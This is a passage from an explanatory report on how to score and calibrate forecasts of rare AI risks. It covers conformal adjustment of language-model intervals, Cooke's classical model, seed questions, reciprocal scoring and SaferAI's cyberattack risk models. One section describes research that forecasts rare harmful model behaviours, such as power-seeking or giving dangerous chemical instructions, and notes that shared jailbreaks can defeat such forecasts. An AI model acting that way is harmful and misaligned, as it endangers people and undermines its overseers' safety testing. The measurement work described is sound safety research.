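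whatever β is. An analyst can therefore collect many lower ends and take their 5% quantile, then take the 95% quantile of the upper ends, and should get back the model's full 90% interval. If these combined intervals still contained the truth only 60% of the time, truncation could not be the whole explanation. Epstein and colleagues did not run experiments with repeated sampling, which they considered too expensive.

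Vivalt ran every forecast twice, and the two runs had an average correlation of about 97%. This is consistent with the hypothesis, because most of these models had good coverage, which implies a β near 1 and little variation between runs. GPT-5.1 had the lowest coverage and also varied most between runs, with a correlation of 90%, as expected under truncation. But six models is a very small sample, and these correlations are for the models' main forecasts, not for the ends of their intervals.

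The spread of a model's repeated single-number answers is a poor basis for an interval because it mostly measures the model's consistency. In the same data, GPT-6 Astra's forecasts changed by 0.011 standard deviations on average between runs, while their average error was 0.098.

Some results are hard to explain by truncation alone. On American health statistics, Hobor and colleagues found that the models' median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. Truncation at random points would produce errors in both directions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked models to guess a person's age at death and to state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, the stated probability averaged 34% and the true probability averaged 9.6%. A slice can inflate a probability by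 at most 1/β, so β would have to be below about 28% for truncation to explain this gap.

That study also suggests that models, like people, may be better at judging a given interval than at producing one. Over all margins, the average probability from five reasoning models was 53.5%, compared with a true average of 54.2%. For the older chat models, the average was 66.5%, compared with a true average of 52.8%. Lifespans are an unusually easy subject, though, because statistical agencies publish the whole distribution.

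### Conformal adjustment

An analyst can correct narrow intervals without knowing why they are narrow. Conformal adjustment measures how far the model's intervals miss on questions with known answers, and widens new intervals accordingly. On the log scale, the miss for one question is whichever of these is larger:

log₁₀(lower end) − log₁₀(truth) or log₁₀(truth) − log₁₀(upper end).

It is positive if the truth is outside the interval and negative if it is inside.

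| Model's 90% interval | Truth | Miss, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3,000 | −0.48 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.30 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.00 |

Suppose the analyst has 19 such questions. Twelve answers fall inside their intervals, so coverage is 63%, and the other seven miss by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 and 2.0 orders of magnitude. For a 90% target with n questions, the analyst counts each answer inside its interval as a miss of 0, sorts all n misses from smallest to largest, and takes the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Here that is the 18th, which is 1.0, so the analyst widens every new interval by one order of magnitude at each end. If the model gives Narrow's interval for a new risk, the adjusted interval is the same as Wide's.

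This works because, if the new question is like the old ones, its miss is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 when all the misses are sorted by size. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest old miss, in which case the widened interval contains the truth.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible sets of test questions. With only 19 questions, there is an 8% chance that the adjusted intervals will have long-run coverage below 80%. A 95% interval needs at least 19 questions, and a 99% interval needs at least 99. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 for their 95% intervals, but with 15, even adjusting the intervals by the largest miss guarantees only 94% coverage.

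On FermiEval, conformal adjustment brought coverage close to the target for all three main models. It also reduced their average interval score by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%, so the better coverage more than made up for the wider intervals.

The researchers also tried a method based on token probabilities, which needs far fewer known answers, or none. They asked GPT-4o-mini to answer with a single integer and recorded the probabilities it gave to the 20 most likely first tokens. They then added up the integers' probabilities, starting with the most likely, until the total passed the target. The lowest and highest integers included were the ends of the interval. The table compares the methods for GPT-4o-mini. Scores are comparable only within a column.

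| | 90% target | 95% target | 99% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, stated intervals | 63% | 59% | 64% |
| Coverage, token probabilities | 85% | 89% | 90% |
| Interval score, stated intervals | 27.9 | 55.6 | 237.6 |
| Interval score, token probabilities | 33.3 | 52.7 | 191.0 |
| Interval score, conformal adjustment | 20.8 | 42.7 | 109.0 |

Using token probabilities raised coverage a lot but worsened the score at the 90% level. Conformal adjustment had the best score in every column. Token probabilities are also unavailable for many models, including the other two in this comparison. Repeated sampling works with any model, but it multiplies the number of model calls, and nobody has shown that it would fix these intervals. Conformal adjustment is the best choice for an analyst with a few dozen suitable known answers.

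The adjustment has to be on the log scale for rare risks. Hobor and colleagues worked on the ordinary scale and measured each miss as a multiple of the interval's width. Their adjustment restored coverage to close to 95% in most cases, with multipliers of 2 to 5. Their formula adds that multiple of the old width on each side of the estimate, which makes the intervals four to ten times as wide, not two to five times as they describe. On the ordinary scale, even a multiplier of 2 would put the lower end of Narrow's interval far below zero for an estimate of 1 in 100,000.

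A regulator who needs a 95% upper limit should calibrate the upper end separately. The standard method guarantees only the interval's total coverage, so whenever the interval misses, the true risk could be above the upper end.

### Why the guarantee does not extend to catastrophes

The guarantee requires the new question to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the order of the questions carries no information about the size of the misses. A question about an unprecedented AI disaster doesn't meet this condition, because questions with known answers concern things that people have measured, and models have usually read about those things or something similar. Nobody knows how much larger the misses would be for a disaster that has never happened.

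If errors follow a bell curve on the log scale and the adjusted intervals have exactly 90% coverage on the test questions, coverage falls to 59% on questions where errors are typically twice as large, and to 42% where they are three times as large. The analyst could not detect this drop from the test results.

Coverage can also fall short on extreme cases within a single subject. In *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026), calibrated 90% intervals for the wind speed of tropical cyclones contained the truth 92% of the time overall. When cyclones strengthened rapidly, every method's coverage fell below 90%, and the main method missed the largest changes in Hurricane Otis. People most need a warning in these cases, although some shortfall is inevitable when cases are selected by their outcome.

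Choosing the test questions carefully can reduce the problem. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which predicts the performance of language models larger than those already measured, recommends choosing calibration cases that lie along the direction of extrapolation. For rare risks, an analyst could calibrate a model on events with known frequencies around 1 in 1,000, then check the adjusted intervals on events around 1 in 100,000. If coverage is lower for the rarer events, the analyst should expect it to drop further for events that are rarer still.

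## Testing forecasters when the event cannot be awaited

Nobody can wait long enough to learn whether Narrow or Wide is right about a disaster that both expect about once in 100,000 years. A tester can ask them other questions whose answers are available, but the weakest part of such a test is usually the argument that their performance on those questions carries over to the disaster.

### Seed questions and the classical model

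A seed question is one whose answer the analyst knows or will soon learn, but the expert doesn't know. Roger Cooke's classical model is the best-known method built on seed questions, and governments and companies have used it for volcanoes, nuclear safety and food-borne disease.

Each expert gives a 5%, 50% and 95% quantile for every seed question. These three numbers divide the possible values into four bins, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst finds the share s of the true values that fell in each bin and compares it with the intended share p:

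T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)],

where N is the number of seed questions. T is zero if the shares match exactly. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, T roughly follows a known curve, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's "statistical accuracy" is the probability that chance alone would produce a T at least this large, so here a higher score is better.

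Suppose one of ten true values falls in the first bin, four in the second, four in the third and one in the fourth. Then T is 20 × (0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45)) = 0.89, and the score is 0.83. No expert can score higher on ten questions, because ten answers can't be split into exactly 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent.

| True values in each bin | Inside the 90% interval | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
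| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 10 of 10 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.39 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4 of 10 | 0.002 |
| 0, 10, 0, 0 | 10 of 10 | 0.001 |

The last expert's intervals contain every answer, but the medians are always too high, which checking coverage alone would miss. Differences between good scores mean little. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe two experts who give identical intervals. One scores 0.83. The other scores 0.39 because four of the answers exactly equal that expert's medians and are counted in the second bin. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good.

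The analyst also calculates an information score, which is higher for more concentrated distributions. For each question, the analyst takes the range that covers every expert's quantiles and the true value if known, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. The analyst then spreads the expert's probability evenly within each bin. If p is the probability in a bin and r is the bin's share of the range, the information score is the sum of p × ln(p/r) over the four bins, averaged over the questions.

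### Uniform or log-uniform

"Evenly" can mean evenly on the ordinary scale or on the log scale. Hanea and Nane recommend the log scale, which gives a log-uniform background, when the experts' answers to a question span more than four orders of magnitude.

Suppose Narrow and Wide sit on a panel whose answers run from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10. On the log scale, Narrow's information score is 1.11 and Wide's is 0.52. This fits Cooke's rule of thumb, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, that doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the interval. On the ordinary scale, with the range cut off at zero, the scores are 7.0 and 6.0. Both forecasters then look extremely well informed, and the difference nearly disappears, because each interval is a tiny part of a range that reaches 1 in 10.

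Even on a log scale, the resulting curve is unsuitable for calculating expected harm. It spreads Narrow's top 5% from 1 in 10,000 up to the end of the panel's range, which is 63% after the extension. This raises Narrow's mean from 2.7 to about 360 in 100,000, even though Narrow's quantiles have not changed. The mean depends almost entirely on how high another panelist's estimate went. An analyst who needs means should ask the experts for them, or agree with each expert on the shape of the tail.

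When experts give 0% as the lower quantile of a small percentage, analysts usually add a tiny number such as 10⁻⁸, according to Hanea and Nane. On the log scale, that arbitrary choice could determine much of the interval's width.

### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is the product of their statistical accuracy and information scores, or zero if their accuracy is below a cut-off. The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' distributions, and normally picks the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the highest product of the same two scores.

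Accuracy affects the product much more than informativeness does. For example, Wide's results on ten seed questions might be 1, 4, 4, 1 and Narrow's 3, 2, 2, 3, with average information scores of 0.52 and 1.11. The products would then be 0.43 and 0.002, and Wide would get more than 99% of the weight even though Narrow is about twice as informative.

Analysts should average experts' distributions rather than their quantiles. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose 90% intervals are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a narrow interval that both experts consider very unlikely to contain the truth.

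### What 49 studies show

Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies from 2006 onwards, in which 530 experts answered seed questions from their own fields. Only 140 of them, about a quarter, had a statistical accuracy above 0.05. Most panels still had one or two experts above that threshold, and the best and worst scores on a panel typically differed by four orders of magnitude or more. Nane and Cooke analysed 6,761 forecasts from these studies. Far too many of the true values fell at the very top or bottom of the experts' distributions, as one would expect from intervals that are too narrow.

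Such differences could be luck, since nearly half the studies used only ten seed questions. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled each panel's answers 1,000 times, giving every made-up expert a random mixture of real experts' answers. If the experts were interchangeable, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. This is strong evidence that some experts are better than others at stating their uncertainty, at least on questions within a single study.

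It is harder to show that weighting by performance produces better forecasts. The true values of the quantities a study asks about usually remain unknown, so researchers set the weights on some of the seed questions, which have known answers, and test the result on the others. Cooke and colleagues set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and found that performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The performance-weighted forecasts were more informative but slightly less statistically accurate, with an average accuracy score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights.

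There are two reasons to be cautious about this comparison. First, with ten seed questions, each test uses only two, and the weights are unstable. In a study of melting ice sheets, 8 of the 20 experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 possible splits, and seven of those eight ranged from none of the weight to all of it. Second, the comparison used the classical model's own measure of quality, which other methods aren't designed to maximise.

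Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, used the log score instead. Their method needs no seed questions. It treats the experts' quantiles as data about a shared underlying distribution, and allows experts with similar backgrounds to make similar errors. Across 45 older studies it beat both equal weights and the classical model, even though the classical model's weights came from the same questions used to compare them. Some of that advantage may come from the choice of curve, because the log score requires a full curve and Wilson and colleagues had to choose one to fit to three quantiles.

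The data make a good case for asking experts about their uncertainty even when only a single number is needed. Cooke and colleagues compared the average of the experts' medians with the median of a performance-weighted combination of their distributions. The average's error was typically 1.65 times as large, so combining the distributions made the errors 39% smaller, though they call this a 65% reduction. With equal weights, the errors were still 32% smaller. These figures are geometric means, which a few huge errors hardly affect. Ordinary averages would be risky. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) finds that the errors of experts' single-number forecasts have very fat tails, and shows with simulated data that averages from such distributions may never converge.

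### Gaming the accuracy score

Critics object that statistical accuracy is not a proper scoring rule. Nane and Cooke reply that the full weight, with its cut-off, is proper in the long run, meaning that over a very large set of questions, experts maximise their expected score by stating quantiles that match the frequencies they expect over the whole set.

That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an expert can match the frequencies over a whole set while knowing nothing about any question in it. In one example, a trickster has to estimate the heights of ten buildings. For four of them, the trickster gives a 5% quantile of zero, a median of a billion metres and a 95% quantile one metre higher. For another four, the quantiles are one millimetre, two millimetres and a billion metres. For the last two, all three quantiles are absurdly high in one case and absurdly low in the other. The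 numbers of true heights in the four ranges separated by the quantiles are then 1, 4, 4 and 1, which gives the maximum score of 0.83. The trickster also gets a high information score, because that score is higher when the quantiles are close together, wherever the truth lies.

An analyst would notice these answers but might not notice milder ones. Analysts should therefore score experts who stand to gain from a high weight with the log interval score, which penalises every absurdly wide interval and every miss.

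Nane and Cooke reply that ordinary proper scores can rank a badly calibrated expert above a well-calibrated one. In their example, two forecasters each give 1,000 forecasts of rain, spread evenly over ten probabilities from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days with forecasts below 50% and on 99% of the others. The second gets the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.17. That ranking seems right, because the second forecaster separated wet days from dry ones almost perfectly, and anyone who knew the record could correct the stated probabilities. An unprecedented disaster has no such record, so calibration deserves more weight there than it does for rain.

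### When seed questions share a cause

The accuracy score assumes that seed questions are independent. Analysts often choose questions that aren't, such as the number of terrorist attacks in each of eight regions in the same year. One unexpected global surge would put most of the true values above everybody's medians, so even an expert with reasonable probabilities would seem badly calibrated.

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, measured this effect by simulating perfectly calibrated experts. A test at the 5% level should reject about 5% of them.

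| Seed questions | Rejected, independent questions | Rejected, strongly related questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 14% |
| 30 | 5% | 39% |
| 100 | 6% | 68% |

Adding questions makes the problem worse, because the test counts each one as new evidence. In the most extreme case, 100 related questions contained only as much information as 13 independent ones. Under Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions can contain more information than about 15 independent ones.

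Most experts still appear badly calibrated after accounting for dependence between seed questions. In 45 published studies, 75% of experts had calibration scores below 0.05. The figure would still be 53% if their seed questions were worth only half as many independent ones. Calleo also estimated the dependence in three studies on violence and on oil markets, where 18 to 21 seed questions were worth about 11 to 13 independent ones. In one of these studies, all 15 experts had scored below 0.001. The correction brought only one expert close to 0.05, and the panel as a whole still did badly.

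Correcting for dependence makes bad experts harder to detect. If an expert's intervals are 65% as wide as they should be, the test detects this 65% of the time with 30 independent questions, but only 34% of the time with moderately related questions and a correct adjustment. In Calleo's simulations, the correction did not improve the combined forecasts, but skipping the search for the best cut-off did. Compared with equal weights, plain performance weights reduced the pinball loss on new questions by 16 to 19%, while weights with an optimised cut-off changed it by between −6% and +1%.

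The outcomes of seed questions about AI are especially likely to share a cause. Ten questions about next year's benchmark scores all depend on how fast models improve, so a panel that misjudges the pace can miss all ten. A better set would mix questions about fraud losses, software vulnerabilities, laboratory accidents and the reliability of safeguards.

Even with a good mixture, performance on seed questions may not transfer to the real question. Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by how close they are to the real question, with forecasts in the same field at the top and known facts from a neighbouring field as a "last resort". They suggest using at least 15 seed questions, in exactly the same format as the real ones. They also cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles tended to be worse at judging how strongly quantities depend on one another. Risk models need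 both skills, so good scores on single quantities don't show that an expert judges correlations well. For an unprecedented disaster, every seed question comes from a neighbouring field at best, so the exchangeability condition from the previous section fails as well.

### Nearer questions that do resolve

Forecasters can also be tested on early developments that bear on the disaster. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included both questions about 2100 and questions that would resolve within a few years. Its 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, discussed their forecasts and tried to persuade one another, but they still disagreed about AI at the end.

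| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |

By mid-2025, enough of the nearer-term questions had resolved for the Forecasting Research Institute to score them. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The next table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and to an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

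| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions. If the questions were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depended on the same surge in language models' abilities, and if they count as a single question, the odds are only about 3 to 1. Over all the resolved questions, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy had no clear relationship with how much existential risk they expected.

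The results on the nearer questions do not show that the experts' 3% is closer to the truth than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Those questions tested the forecasters' views on the pace of AI progress, but not their views on what would follow from it. Suppose two forecasters both gave fast progress a 10% chance and AI catastrophe a 0.4% chance. The first thought catastrophe had a 4% chance if progress was fast and none otherwise, while the second thought the pace made no difference. After fast progress, the first should raise the estimate of catastrophe to 4%, and the second should stay at 0.4%.

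A later study by the institute shows the same gap. In 2025 it asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most experts did not expect models to do this before 2030, but tests soon indicated that OpenAI's o3 already had. That forecast was clearly wrong, but it is far harder to check whether the risk then rises fivefold. If the true figure is 1.5% a year, it would take about 245 years on average for the evidence to favour 1.5% over 0.3% by 20 to 1.

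Repeated surveys, such as the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, will produce many more resolved questions. The results can show who follows AI closely and revises their views sensibly. But most of these questions have probabilities between a few per cent and 95%, and skill in that range is weak evidence that someone can tell a probability of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million.

### Predicting other people's answers

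The tournament could not reward accuracy about 2100, so it rewarded participants partly for predicting what other groups would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. The idea is that if the other group is well informed and trying hard, your best guess of its median forecast is close to your best guess of the truth. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed the method in 2021, in *Reciprocal Scoring*, and found that it produced forecasts about as accurate as ordinary scoring did on questions with known answers.

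The method fails when the other group has a bias that forecasters can foresee. Suppose the true yearly risk is 1 in 100,000, and the other group's median is 1 in 1,000. If the score is the squared base-10 log error against that median, a forecaster who reports the truth gets a penalty of 4, and one who copies the group gets 0. Random error in the median, by contrast, adds the same amount to every forecaster's expected penalty, so it favors none of them on average. Whole professions may share a bias about rare risks from AI.

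Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" (2004) is designed to protect minority views. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The main part of the penalty is the logarithm of an answer's predicted share divided by its actual share, and lower is better. If 30% of a panel say that a risk is above 1 in 10,000, and the panel had predicted 15%, those people get ln(0.15/0.30) = −0.69. The rest get ln(0.85/0.70) = 0.19, which is worse. Prelec proved that, under certain assumptions about a large panel, answering honestly is each person's best response if everyone else is honest. However, a panel that sincerely believes something false can still get good scores.

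### Checking forecasts against each other

Coherence checks test whether a forecaster's estimates are consistent with each other, so they don't require knowing the outcome or consulting other people. The chance of extinction from AI can't exceed the chance of extinction from any cause, and the chance of a disaster by 2050 can't exceed the chance of one by 2100. An analyst can also ask for the same probability in two ways. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000. The disaster happens if and only if three steps all occur, and the forecaster gives these steps conditional probabilities of 10%, 5% and 10%. The product is 5 in 10,000, which differs from the direct estimate by 0.7 orders of magnitude, so at least one of the two answers must be wrong.

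Some evidence links coherence with accuracy. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski and colleagues corrected people's incoherent answers and gave more weight to those who had been more coherent. This improved the combined forecast by up to 30% over a simple average. Paleka and colleagues found a similar relationship for language models in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). The less a trader could earn by betting against a model's contradictory forecasts, the better the model's Brier score tended to be.

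For rare risks, the profit a trader could make from a forecaster's inconsistent probabilities is a poor measure of the inconsistency, because the gap between 1 in 10,000 and 5 in 10,000 is worth almost nothing on a one-dollar bet. Measuring the gap in orders of magnitude is more informative. Even then, coherence checks can only expose errors that conflict with each other. A forecaster who makes every rare probability a thousand times too small can pass every check if the probabilities they give for the steps leading to each event multiply to the same figure.

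### Extrapolating the rate of rare model failures

Some AI failures are rare in testing but common enough in deployment to count. A company can predict their rate from a small sample, then check the prediction with a much larger test. Wu and Hilton did this for single tokens, checking their predictions against billions of model runs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues studied behaviour closer to what a safety team worries about, such as seeking power or giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals.

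Counting failures wastes information, because a query with a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer looks the same as a safe one if the model answers it once. Jones and colleagues estimated each query's own probability of producing the behaviour. For a fixed piece of text, this is the product of the probabilities the model gives to the successive tokens, while broader kinds of behaviour require repeated sampling. They then looked at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries.

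The method assumes that, in the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of queries with a probability above p falls linearly as −ln(−ln p) rises, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the highest probability is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth-highest is 1 in a million. The tenth-highest of 1,000 is roughly the highest one would expect among 100. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 therefore cuts the exponent from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds, and the extrapolation applies that factor to each further tenfold increase.

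| Number of queries | Exponent | Probability for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

The model would almost certainly look safe if it answered each of the 1,000 test queries once, but in deployment it is thus likely to meet a query that makes it misbehave 1 time in 15. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict the emergence of harmful behaviour over up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries, equivalent to going from 1,000 to a million.

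The extrapolation is sensitive to a few extreme queries. If the tenth-highest probability in the example had been 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million, the factor would be four-fifths, and the forecast for a million queries would be 1 in 112. The published method therefore fits a line to several of the highest values instead of using two.

The bigger weakness is that the forecast assumes deployment queries will resemble the test queries. Attackers search for inputs that work, and if one finds and shares a reliable jailbreak, the worst queries will be much worse than the line predicts. The forecast also covers only the model's output, not the probability that somebody will use the instructions successfully.

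Within those limits, this is the only one of these substitutes that tests forecasts of very small probabilities of AI failure against measured values. A company could also use it to test people, by asking its experts for 90% intervals for the failure rate before running the large test, then scoring them with the log interval score. Repeating this for unrelated kinds of failure would produce seed questions about AI itself, with true values that could be as low as the large test can measure.

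## Applying the scores to AI risk assessments and safety cases

In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The models contain thousands of estimates, hardly any of which can be checked against a known answer.

### Nine experts and five personas

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that they approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine took part. Each expert saw a task from a hacking benchmark and the value of a factor without AI, such as the number of groups carrying out these attacks. The expert then estimated what the value would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve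 this task but nothing harder.

Each expert made 50 estimates in the four-step format, one for each combination of ten factors and five tasks. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters ran a workshop between their two rounds of answers.

SaferAI also put the questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five simulated security experts. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The risk model multiplies three kinds of quantity (attackers, attempts and damage), so if all three were 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. In the full model, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

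The close agreement on probabilities is less impressive than it looks, because a probability can't exceed 1, which leaves less room to disagree, and because everyone started from the same baseline probability for the case without AI.

The simulated experts were also more certain. Their answers varied less from one persona to another, and their uncertainty about the total did not grow steadily as the hypothetical AI became more capable, whereas the human experts' did. This may have distorted some of the other eight models, for which SaferAI used only simulated experts. In two of them, espionage and ransomware against large companies, current AI appeared to reduce the risk. This was partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder attackers, and partly because they replaced wide, lopsided intervals with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowers the mean even if the median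 stays the same.

Murray and colleagues had no true values to score the intervals against, so they checked whether experts gave wider intervals when their estimates were far from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts, with a mean of 0.38. This measures whether experts take disagreement seriously, and an expert who confidently disagreed with the group and was right would do badly on it. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

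### Model panels tested against known answers

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested panels of simulated experts on questions with known answers. In a Delphi study, experts answer in rounds and see an anonymous summary of the others' views between rounds. For the test, five simulated experts saw how often various AI agents succeeded on a cybersecurity benchmark and estimated, in a single round, the success rate of one agent whose result was missing. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

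| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Guessing the other agents' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The correlation between estimates and true rates was between 0.91 and 0.98. It largely disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the panels' estimates relied on prior information about the agents. The estimates were probably not just recalled from published results, because GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points on average and Opus 4.1 by 13.4 when prompted for the Cybench results with no other information.

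These are good results for ordinary percentages, but an estimate that is off by five percentage points is useless for a risk of 1 in 1,000. The same problem arises within BountyBench, where the ten agents found between 0% and 12.5% of the vulnerabilities they were asked to detect, and four found none. At rates this low, an estimate can be several times too high and still be off by only a few percentage points.

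Lorenz and Fritz used the Brier score for the single estimates, treating each benchmark task as a yes-or-no event. Across the three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 scored 0.129 and Opus 4.1 scored 0.128. A forecast that always gave the overall success rate would have scored 0.163. For intervals they report only coverage, which was between 39% and 80% depending on the benchmark, and they warn against reading the estimated ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. Neither they nor SaferAI reports an interval score, which would need a fixed confidence level.

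*Scalable Delphi* also compares the panels with human experts. In an earlier study of malware, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5.0 percentage points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. Agreement with a human panel is a weak test because the result depends on which panel one picks.

On SaferAI's ransomware questions, the model panels again did better on probabilities than on quantities. These are the median estimates for the most capable AI system:

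| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups carrying out attacks | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives 8,370 attempts a year for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1, 19 times as many. SaferAI's simulated experts had given lower estimates than the human experts, while Opus 4.1 gave much higher ones, so no single correction would suit every model. Discussion made the disagreement between models harder to see because it brought personas on the same model closer together. On the ransomware questions, those personas differed by 2.4 points per task before the discussion and 0.5 after it, while the gap between models fell only from 4.8 to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the first-round spread and the disagreement between models indicate uncertainty better than the final spread within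 a panel.

One large gap between the human experts and the model panels came from the wording of a question. The experts' worksheet said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. When asked for the average ransom, the human experts started from $550,000, but four of the five personas on each model started from 30% of that, or $165,000, which is half an order of magnitude lower. Once the question specified victims who pay, the model panels also started close to $550,000. Scoring rules can't correct this kind of ambiguity, so an auditor has to look for it before scoring anything.

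### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a regulator limits expected damage to $1 billion a year, and a company submits a simplified model of ransomware attacks on small businesses. The medians for groups and for attempts come from SaferAI's human experts' estimates for the most capable AI system. All the other figures are invented.

| Input | Median | 90% interval | When someone can check it |
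|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 2.5% to 10% | Now, in a test |
| Groups carrying out attacks | 30 | 15 to 60 | After a year |
| Attempts per group per year | 400 | 200 to 800 | After a year |
| Damage per successful attack | $250,000 | $125,000 to $500,000 | After a year |
| Worldwide attack costing $1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 a year | Disputed | Perhaps never |

The auditor first chooses a scoring rule for each input. The first four vary by factors rather than fixed amounts, so the auditor uses the log interval score for their intervals. The expected damage is calculated from their means, so the auditor also asks for a mean for each and scores it with Itakura–Saito loss. The last input is a yes-or-no forecast and gets the log score, but a year without such an attack will provide almost no evidence of the forecast's accuracy.

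Excluding the worldwide attack, the medians multiply to $150 million a year. If the four inputs are independent and follow bell curves on the log scale, the mean is $214 million and the expected damage has a 1.2% chance of exceeding the limit. With these figures, the company would probably get approval.

The auditor then gives the company's experts 20 seed questions of the same kind, such as last year's number of attacks on hospitals. Only 10 of their 90% intervals contain the answer. As explained earlier, intervals with 50% coverage must be 2.4 times as wide on the log scale to reach 90%. This widens the interval for the number of groups from 15–60 to about 6–160. If the experts' errors follow a bell curve, the wider intervals improve their expected log interval score from 3.3 to 1.8 per question, because the smaller penalty for misses outweighs the larger penalty for width.

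| Version of the model | Median | Mean | 90% interval | Chance of being over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | $150 million | $214 million | $38 million to $600 million | 1.2% |
| Widened | $150 million | $1.2 billion | $5 million to $4.4 billion | 18% |
| Widened, inputs correlated | $150 million | $8.3 billion | $1.4 million to $16 billion | 25% |
| Widened, success rate measured | $90 million | $440 million | $5 million to $1.7 billion | 9% |

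Widening the intervals does not change the median but raises the mean nearly sixfold, to just over the limit. The chance that the risk exceeds the limit rises by a factor of about 15.

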